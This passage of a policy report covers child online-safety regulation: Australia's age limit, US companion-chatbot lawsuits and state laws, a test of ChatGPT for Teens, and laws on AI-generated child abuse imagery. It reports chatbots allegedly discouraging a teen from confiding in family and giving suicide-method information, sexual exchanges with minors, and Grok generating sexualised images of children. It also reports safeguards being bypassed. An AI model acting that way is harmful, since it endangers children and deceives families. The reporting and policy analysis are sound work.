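Supporters of the age limit say it gives parents a rule they can point to. The government compares it to the minimum drinking age, which some teenagers also break (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)). The comparison is fair in that a law can change what people think is normal before it changes most people's behaviour. But bars that serve children risk losing their licences, and no platform has yet faced anything similar.

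In October 2024, more than 140 academics and child welfare and civil society groups signed an open letter that called an age limit too blunt and asked the government to make platforms safer instead. The limit doesn't change the product for children who get past it or for teenagers once they turn 16. A child under 16 who watches without an account also loses whatever protections came with one.

Privacy is the other main objection, and banning compulsory identity documents only partly addresses it. To find under-16s, Meta uses AI to scan posts, bios and captions for clues such as birthday parties and school grades. Most adults avoid a document check this way, but Meta has to analyse what they write.

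Parliament has since partly met the objection about design. On 25 November 2026 it passed a digital duty of care. *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), from the Senate committee that examined the bill, discusses its provisions on risk assessments and harmful design features. The lower house had added a clause on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage a child to depend on them in place of people. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) points out that a chatbot must do both to breach the clause, so a friendly chatbot isn't automatically in breach. The clause also doesn't bar children from using chatbots. The first powers under the Act, against nudification services, were in effect by early December.

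### Where the speed came from

Australia's constitution helps explain why the age limit stayed in force while opponents challenged it, whereas American judges blocked COPA for a decade. It doesn't explain why Australia regulated standalone chatbots before Britain, since British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament. Australia acted earlier because its 2021 Act was broad and its regulator was willing to reject weak draft codes. Ofcom, the British regulator, had comparable expertise, but its statute didn't cover those chatbots.

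Political agreement mattered more than the regulator for the social media age limit. The government announced its plan for a duty of care in the same month that Parliament passed the limit. The duty took another two years to become law, and the opposition said it would not vote for it. Britain has had a general online safety law since 2023 and plans a similar age limit for 2027.

Having a standing regulator has not led to quick penalties against large companies, though the regulator can win changes without penalties. In August 2026, Roblox gave eSafety an enforceable undertaking to stop adults from contacting under-16s without a parent's consent and to make those children's accounts private by default. By then, the standard requiring both measures had applied for 20 months.

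## Companion chatbots in the United States

Families were the first to sue chatbot companies. State legislatures then passed laws on disclosure and self-harm, and state attorneys general began suing developers in 2026. Congress has not passed a chatbot law, and no American agency has the powers that Australia's eSafety Commissioner used to bring companion chatbots under binding rules.

### The first lawsuits

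Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Its users talk to characters that other users have created, including fictional heroes, therapists and romantic partners. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a general assistant, but people also use it for companionship and personal advice.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who used Character.AI, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. Garcia alleged that he had become dependent on chatbots that exchanged sexual messages with him, and that the company had released the app knowing it was unsafe for children. She also sued Google. According to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*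 (2026), Character.AI's founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them. The companies contested her claims.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after many conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages without anyone intervening. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had bypassed its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

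Both accounts could be largely true, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still do harm in the rest of the conversation. The families have written records of what the chatbot told their children, a kind of evidence that plaintiffs against Instagram mostly lacked. But these records can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and suicide usually has several causes.

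Also in August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistaken and said it had removed them. A developer's claim that it never intended a particular chatbot reply is much weaker when its staff have approved written examples of such replies.

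### Speech, products and Section 230

Garcia's case produced the first important ruling on whether a chatbot's replies are legally speech. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the replies because users have a right to receive speech regardless of its source. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights but said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as expression.

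There are good arguments both for and against treating chatbot output as speech. No one at Character.AI chooses a given sentence or means anything by it, so the output is unlike a newspaper article. But a rule that chatbot output is never speech would let a government ban chatbots from criticising it, and people would lose access to that criticism, which the First Amendment normally protects.

Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product. Manufacturers are liable for defective products, but courts generally don't treat ideas as products, so a reader can't sue a publisher over a bad idea in a book. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where she complained about ideas the chatbots expressed. Courts drew a similar line for Snapchat's speed filter. That line is harder to draw for a chatbot, because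 the trained model is both the company's design and the source of every sentence. A claim that developers trained a model to keep lonely teenagers talking could count as a complaint about design or about ideas.

Character.AI did not invoke Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case, so she did not rule on whether it applied. The company might have had a better claim to the statute's protection than most chatbot companies, because its users write the descriptions that shape each character.

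Higher courts never reviewed Conway's ruling. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The parties did not make the terms public. The settlement came less than 15 months after the complaint, which is fast for American litigation, but it left other judges free to disagree with Conway. It also doesn't end the regulatory lag, because no court ordered Character.AI to pay a penalty or change its product.

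### California's SB 243

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes it as the first companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors.

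The California Legislature's statute *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. Coverage depends on what a system can do rather than what its developer built it for, so the statute probably covers ChatGPT, which can remember earlier conversations and reply warmly to someone who is lonely. In Britain, by contrast, coverage still depends on features such as web search.

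An operator has these main duties:

- It must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human.
- It must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. An operator without one may not let its chatbot talk to users at all.
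- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI and repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, with a reminder to take a break.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
- From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and on how many crisis referrals it made.

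These requirements are modest. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every night may never see a reminder. The rules for minors also share a weakness with COPPA, because an operator that doesn't know a user's age doesn't owe them those protections. The referral counts will be hard to interpret because a high number could mean that a chatbot detects distress well or that many of its users are distressed.

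SB 243's private right of action could make enforcement stronger. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can ask a court to order changes, and can recover legal fees plus either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. Courts will have to decide what counts as one violation. If every missing reminder counts separately, a child who should have received 100 could claim $100,000. But the child would have to show an injury, so a parent who merely notices that the reminders don't work can't sue under this provision. No court appears to have awarded damages under the law so far.

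Hours after signing a chatbot law in October 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). The bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure that the software couldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. Newsom feared that this would amount to a complete ban. His concern was reasonable, because developers can make such replies rare but can't guarantee that a language model will never produce one.

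### New York's two laws

New York acted before California. According to RCBizJournal, a law passed with the state budget in May 2025 took effect on 5 November and requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Chatbots must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The law protects both adults and children, so a company cannot avoid these requirements by not knowing a user's age.

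Only the state attorney general can enforce New York's companion chatbot law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The attorney general can act before anyone is hurt, whereas users in California can sue only after they have been injured. But if the attorney general's staff are busy with other cases, New York's law goes unenforced.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law on 28 October 2026. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the law prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these features include suggesting to a minor that the chatbot is human, claiming to have a relationship with them, flattering them, making emotional appeals and presenting output as personal opinion. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs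 youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must check ages by several methods, including at least one that does not rely on a government document, and then delete the age data.

Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports a maximum civil penalty of $25,000. That amount is trivial for OpenAI if it applies to a whole case, but serious if it applies to each child. The attorney general can also seek damages, the destruction of data and the shutdown of a chatbot, as Levy notes, and a company would fear a shutdown far more than the fine.

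This law's validity may depend on whether a chatbot's output is speech, a question Conway left open. If it is speech, a ban on flattery or opinions restricts it because of its content, and New York will have to justify the ban under the demanding test that COPA failed. If the output is simply how a product behaves, the law will be much easier to defend. California's older duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis line is less open to challenge because it requires a short factual message and leaves most of the conversation unregulated.

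### Washington, Oregon and Adam's Law

Washington and Oregon enacted chatbot laws in March 2026, and Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) says both take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's bill passed the House 74 to 21 and the Senate 43 to 5, according to the Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026). Idaho also enacted a chatbot law. The table compares how four of the state laws treat minors. Its first three columns draw on the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

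| | California (SB 243) | Oregon | Washington | New York (2026 law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for minors apply when | Operator knows the user's age | Operator knows or has reason to believe | Operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to children | Company must check ages |
| Reminder that the chatbot is AI | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | Every hour | Chatbot may not suggest it is human |
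| Emotional manipulation | No rule | No simulated emotional dependence | No excessive praise, romantic bonds or discouraging breaks | No flattery, emotional appeals or claimed relationships |
| Who can enforce | Injured users | Injured users | Injured users, under consumer protection law | Attorney general |

Oregon's "reason to believe" standard addresses much of the knowledge problem. A company whose chatbot receives a message about fifth-grade homework has reason to believe the user is a child, even if no employee sees the message.

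Washington's law regulates chatbot design most extensively, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it leaves some important terms undefined. A tutoring chatbot that congratulates a struggling student might be giving "excessive praise". The law also bars chatbots from encouraging children to keep information from "trusted adults", which is sensible in most families but could endanger a child whose parent is abusive. Companies that operate in all these states may apply the strictest requirement everywhere, such as an hourly reminder.

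California went beyond SB 243 on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, companies must also assess the risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit, but the audit reports stay confidential. An earlier version of the bill passed the state senate 39 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026).

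OpenAI supported the bill. It had its own reasons to want one clear standard while it faced dozens of lawsuits, but the law requires more than its safeguards could deliver in tests that autumn. Parental alerts are the most debatable part of the law. An alert that a child is suicidal may let a parent save the child's life, but teenagers who expect an alert may stop confiding in anyone, including the chatbot. Legislators had little evidence on how many teenagers would react that way.

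Critics object to both the number of laws and their content. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns of a patchwork that would be hard to comply with and do little to protect children. Ambrose favors transparency, narrow safeguards against documented harms and better parental controls over age checks and bans. The warning about a patchwork is fair, as the table shows. The case for parental controls is less convincing, since fewer than 1% of Snap's young users had them.

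### The GUARD Act and other federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for under-18s, require age verification for chatbots and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. It had not become law by early December 2026. If it passes, the ban will probably face a First Amendment challenge, and it will be harder to defend than the age checks in *Paxton*, because many conversations with a companion are lawful for a 16-year-old.

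Several milder bills compete with it. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed in June 2026, would set federal rules for safety, privacy and parental controls (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). The KIDS Act included its own chatbot bill, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved others alongside KOSA in August. But Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators consider the House package "toothless".

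The chatbot bills are therefore caught in the same dispute between the House and Senate that has delayed KOSA. Their advantage over KOSA is that members of both parties sponsor them and nobody has to decide whether a feed of other people's posts is design or speech. Whether a chatbot's own replies are speech is a newer question, and Congress may prefer to let state laws test it first.

### The FTC and the attorneys general

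In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and Snap, to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit harm to children and make money from users' engagement. It used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require any suspicion of wrongdoing. The study can't end in a penalty, but the FTC can use what it learns in later cases. The study began within three years of ChatGPT's launch.

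The FTC's later investigation is more threatening to the companies. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed that it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so child safety may be only part of the investigation.

The FTC usually can't fine a chatbot company for a first offence under its general consumer protection law, even if it finds that the company deceived the public. It can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. COPPA allows fines for a first offence, but only for misusing the data of children under 13.

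State attorneys general often have stronger powers. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and in June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating the company.

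The eight states are following New Mexico's approach to Meta. They argue that OpenAI broke state consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

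A deception claim largely avoids the argument over whether chatbot output is speech, because it concerns what OpenAI told the public. The states will need to show at least that the company's assurances were misleading, and possibly that the company knew they were. In the cases against Meta, much of this was established through internal documents, and the states may not yet have similar documents from OpenAI.

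OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that apply to the whole industry. Its product has changed since many of the events in the complaints, and the Associated Press notes that all the allegations may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August. This could affect what a court orders, though it wouldn't excuse any earlier deception.

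Besides protections for children, the states suing OpenAI want courts to stop it from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Such an order would be far harder for a judge to supervise than a rule on parental alerts, and arguing about it could slow the parts of the cases that concern teenagers.

### What companies changed for teenagers

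| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Announced a separate, more restricted model for under-18s |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Introduced parental controls |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Began applying an under-18 experience to accounts it predicted belonged to minors |
| January 2026 | Meta | Announced a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters |
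| August 2026 | OpenAI | Launched ChatGPT for Teens |

OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine family sued. Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat the day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, and about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243. SB 243 didn't require this change, which went much further than the law's reminder every three hours. Lawsuits are a likelier cause, since Character.AI was defending several at the time. But the company had no doubt been preparing for some time, and the exact dates may be coincidental.

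Character.AI restricted its product the most. It first limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then removed open-ended chat for them on 25 November and offered ways to make stories and videos with characters instead. The change removes the main risk for any teenager the company correctly identifies as under 18.

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and changed what they see. A parent who links an account can set hours when the teenager can't use the chatbot and can receive alerts in some dangerous situations. OpenAI predicts users' ages from signals such as when they are active, what they talk about and how old the account is. ChatGPT for Teens adds a study mode, break reminders and a filter for sensitive content that teenagers can't switch off. OpenAI's rules also say the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it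 has feelings.

### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* is the most detailed independent test of these protections. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it reviews. Its testers ran a set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after the launch on 18 August. They ran more than 4,000 prompts in total.

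Some protections worked. For example, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch, it failed to refer users to crisis services in more than a quarter of the mental health conversations where the institute thought it should. It also missed the institute's 95% standard on three of the five most severe harms. Teenagers could leave parent-set study hours by deleting the "@study" prefix.

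Parental alerts also did poorly. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts on which testers had discussed sensitive topics for weeks. OpenAI may have designed the system to wait for a pattern, because parents would ignore alerts if they received one after every dark joke. Even so, a parent who has just linked an account would expect a warning if their child talked about wanting to die.

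The age prediction results are also worrying, though the evidence is thinner. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days, and none of the accounts switched to the teenage version. The prediction model relies partly on long-term patterns of use, and an adult tester's account might not look much like a real child's. But an account did not switch even after its tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Under Oregon's law, that statement would presumably give OpenAI a reason to believe that the user was a minor.

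The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safer. The findings on crisis referrals and alerts are serious enough to justify fixing those features quickly, but they do not show whether teenagers would be safer without ChatGPT. Some would switch to chatbots with weaker safeguards, and the test did not compare the risks with the help other teenagers get with schoolwork or from crisis referrals when they do appear.

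A before-and-after comparison also can't fully separate the effects of the new features for teenagers from those of other changes OpenAI made to its models in the same weeks. Companies could make such tests more informative by giving outside researchers stable test accounts and telling them when a model changes. The audits under California's new law could provide this kind of access, but the public won't see the reports.

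### Four years and counting

The table gives the lags in years up to early December 2026.

| | SB 243, from Character.AI's launch | SB 243, from ChatGPT's launch | New York's 2025 law, from Character.AI's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative lag | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Commencement lag | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Enforcement lag so far | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Regulatory lag so far | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The early laws took effect very soon after they were passed because they required little that companies couldn't already do. Italy had issued binding orders against both Replika and ChatGPT by the end of March 2023, before any American state had a companion chatbot law.

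The Youth AI Safety Institute cites a 2026 survey in which 40% of American children aged 9 to 17 mentioned using ChatGPT. If use rose in a straight line from zero at launch to 40% on 1 January 2026, when SB 243's duties began, children had by then accumulated roughly 0.6 user-years of exposure each (half of 3.1 × 0.4). This overstates regular use, because some of those children may have tried ChatGPT only once. Exposure has continued to build up since then for children outside California and New York.

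The New Mexico judge restricted Meta's chatbots in August 2026, 3.9 years after Character.AI's launch. If Meta counts as a major chatbot provider, the order may already have ended the regulatory lag. Counting it seems generous, though, because the state sued over social media and only later added the chatbots, and the order does not cover Character.AI or ChatGPT.

OpenAI's first penalty is more likely to come from state attorneys general, using consumer protection laws that predate chatbots, so the whole delay would be enforcement lag. New Mexico won its verdict against Meta 2.3 years after suing. At the same pace, Florida would get a verdict against OpenAI in the autumn of 2028, almost six years after ChatGPT's launch. A settlement could come sooner, particularly if OpenAI's internal documents are as damaging as Meta's were.

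## AI-generated sexual images of children

Congress has not agreed on a chatbot law, but in April 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 to pass a bill on sexual images, including those made with AI. A year later Britain banned AI tools built to make sexual images of children. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned nudification apps, which use AI to make sexualised or nude images of real people without their consent.

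### What the counts measure

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, first saw AI-generated ones in spring 2023. It published its first research on them that October, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). In the United States, companies that become aware of suspected abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which has tracked reports involving generative AI since January 2023.

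The table draws on IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The number of images for 2024 is the IWF's two-year total minus the other figures.

| Year | AI images (IWF) | AI videos (IWF) | Reports involving AI (NCMEC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | 4,700 |
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | more than 400,000 |
| 2026, first half | 6,310 | – | – |

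IWF analysts look at each file and count it if it is realistic enough for British law to treat it as a photograph. NCMEC counts reports, nearly all of which come from companies, so its total rises when companies search harder or when offenders offend more.

The American figure for 2025 could also be put at 1.5 million. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* includes more than 1.1 million reports from Amazon about suspected abuse material in AI training data, none of which had details that police could act on. Of the remaining 400,000 or so, about 182,000 concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. Another 200,000 didn't explain how AI was involved.

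In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images in six months than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the IWF's published figure. The IWF's comparison is accurate, but 2025 was a low year for still images, with about a third fewer than 2024. The IWF thinks offenders may have moved from images to video, and notes that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look. Where analysts look probably can't explain the increase in videos, from 13 to 3,443. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI accounted for only 1% of the abuse images the IWF acted on in 2025.

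Children's own reports have risen too. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

### Three million images in eleven days

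On 29 December 2025, the social network X introduced a feature that let users alter photos of real people with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People used it to make sexualised images of women and children and posted them publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse and disinformation, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children (SpaceDaily). CCDH sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time, used an AI model to classify them and scaled up the results (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Its researchers checked by hand every image the model had classified as showing a child (Red Hot Cyber).

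The figure of 23,000 is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Even if the sample was random, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. "Sexualised" is also broader than "illegal". It includes pictures of children in bikinis, and the estimate doesn't show how many images a court would count as abuse material. CCDH is a long-standing critic of X, which sued it over earlier research, but a separate *New York Times* analysis also found sexualised images on a very large scale, with at least 1.8 million of women in nine days.

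X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Charging for the feature reduced the number of people who could misuse it, but subscribers still could. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Reuters found that Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

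Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two weeks of the feature's launch and restored access within about a month, after the company promised safeguards. Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that the ICO also opened a case. The European Commission, Ireland's data protection authority and California's attorney general did too. None of these cases appears to have ended in a penalty so far.

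Ofcom's case covers only what happened on X, because the Online Safety Act did not apply to the standalone Grok app. Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before it changed its service, as the Act requires (Taylor Wessing (2026)). This may be the easiest part to prove, since X should have a risk assessment dated before 29 December. Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert.

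CMS expected a provisional decision within a few months, but by mid-October Ofcom had not issued one. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that accounts without age checks could sometimes see pornography on X. The fault had little to do with Grok, and the company fixed it immediately. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about X's duties to protect children from legal but harmful content, without making findings, so that it could finish the rest sooner.

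### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025, created a federal duty for American platforms to remove intimate images at a victim's request. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the duty was not yet in force when the Grok images appeared.

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, or to threaten to do so, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is under 18. That part took effect immediately. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to follow a removal process:

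1. The victim, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without consent.
2. The platform removes the image within 48 hours.
3. The platform also makes reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

The FTC enforces the removal duty and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. It can seek them for a first offence, which it cannot do in most of its consumer protection cases. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have penalised a major platform under the Act.

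NCMEC's figures are a rough baseline for judging the deadline. In 2025 it sent companies more than 172,000 notices about abuse material of all kinds, and they took an average of 2.6 days (about 62 hours) to remove it. If the Act works, that average should fall. But the Act does not cover a tool that makes an image for one user in private, because that tool is not a forum for users' content.

### Who checks a removal request

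Civil liberties groups objected to the Act's removal process, though hardly anyone defended the images. A platform risks a fine if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but faces no liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The person who posted the image has no right under the Act to contest the decision. American copyright law also requires platforms to act on complaints, but it allows the poster to reply and lets people sue over false claims.

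The Electronic Frontier Foundation therefore expects platforms to remove whatever anyone reports, including news photos and consensual adult material. It also worries that encrypted messaging services, which can't see what their users send, might have to weaken encryption to comply. Abuse by powerful people is plausible, since Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law for himself. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims, supported the criminal offence but opposed the removal process for similar reasons.

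Supporters reply that the law covers a narrow category of images and that removal requests must be signed. They also point out that other users can copy an image many times while a moderator reviews it. Their case is strongest for children, because a sexually explicit image of a real child has no lawful audience. But that argument doesn't help someone whose lawful photo a stranger has misreported. A right to appeal after removal would deal with much of the problem without slowing removals, and Congress could still add one.

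### Britain's ban on tools

Since 1994, Britain's law on indecent photographs of children has also covered fakes that look like photographs, so the country did not need a new law against AI-generated images. But someone could own an AI model built to make abuse images without necessarily breaking the law.

In February 2025 the government added a new offence to the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law in April 2026. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to create sexual abuse images of children. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) puts the maximum sentence at five years. The government also extended an existing ban on abuse manuals to cover advice on using AI. Ofcom notes that new legislation also bans nudification tools and requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within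 48 hours.

Most of these offences concern tools made for abuse. They don't require the developer of a general image generator to check before release whether people can misuse it. The government plans to let approved organisations test models for such misuse, but the IWF objects that companies have no legal duty to test or share the results. In a poll published with the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 82% of British adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. A duty to test would affect many more companies than the new offence does, so ministers would probably face more opposition.

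Ofcom has tightened its codes for platforms. In 2025 it proposed that they use hash matching to catch intimate images shared without consent. Hash matching turns a known image into a digital fingerprint and compares new uploads with it. After the Grok incident, Ofcom fast-tracked the decision, and platforms had until 30 September 2026 to start hash matching or prove that their own systems worked (Ofcom, 2026).

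Hash matching compares images with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, so it can catch reposted images but not one that an AI tool has just made. Ofcom's 2025 proposals also included software to detect abuse images that are not on any list, which would help with new AI images but would make more mistakes. On 16 November 2026, Ofcom announced rules that require sites and apps to take stronger measures against child sexual abuse material (Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026)). Changes to its codes must go to Parliament before they take effect.

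### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, in November 2025. Its AI part was mainly meant to simplify the AI Act and postpone the duties on high-risk systems. After the Grok incident, the European Parliament and national governments added a ban on nudification apps, which also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The ban began to apply on 2 December, eleven months after X launched its feature. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

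The ban was part of a bill that would also postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. This helped the ban, because governments and companies that wanted the delay needed the bill to pass before that date.

EU criminal law has changed more slowly. In February 2024 the Commission proposed making AI-generated abuse material a crime throughout the EU, but lawmakers were still negotiating in March 2026, according to IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). An app that makes such images can be banned across the EU while possessing them is still legal in some member states.

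### Why lawmakers moved quickly

Existing criminal law gave Britain a head start, but it explains less about the EU, where the law varied, or the United States, where the Supreme Court struck down a ban on wholly computer-generated images in 2002. Since then, American law has clearly covered altered images of identifiable children, but whether it covers wholly synthetic images has been less certain unless they are obscene.

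The institutions built to handle older abuse material probably helped in all three places. NCMEC has run its reporting line since 1998 and shares more than 12 million fingerprints of known images with 78 companies. It started counting reports involving AI within months of the first popular image generators, while nobody was keeping a similar count of harmful conversations between chatbots and children.

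The politics were also easier. Opponents of KOSA can point to lawful posts that platforms might delete, such as information about being gay, but there is no comparable example for sexual images of children. No large company depends on such images for revenue, whereas Meta would lose advertising income if teenagers spent less time on Instagram.

Attaching measures to bills already under way saved time in Britain and the EU, but not in the United States. Congressional leaders put the TAKE IT DOWN Act into a spending package in December 2024, and the package collapsed. The House passed the Act as a separate bill four months later, which suggests that broad agreement mattered more than whether the Act was attached to another bill.

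### Rising reports and foreign tools

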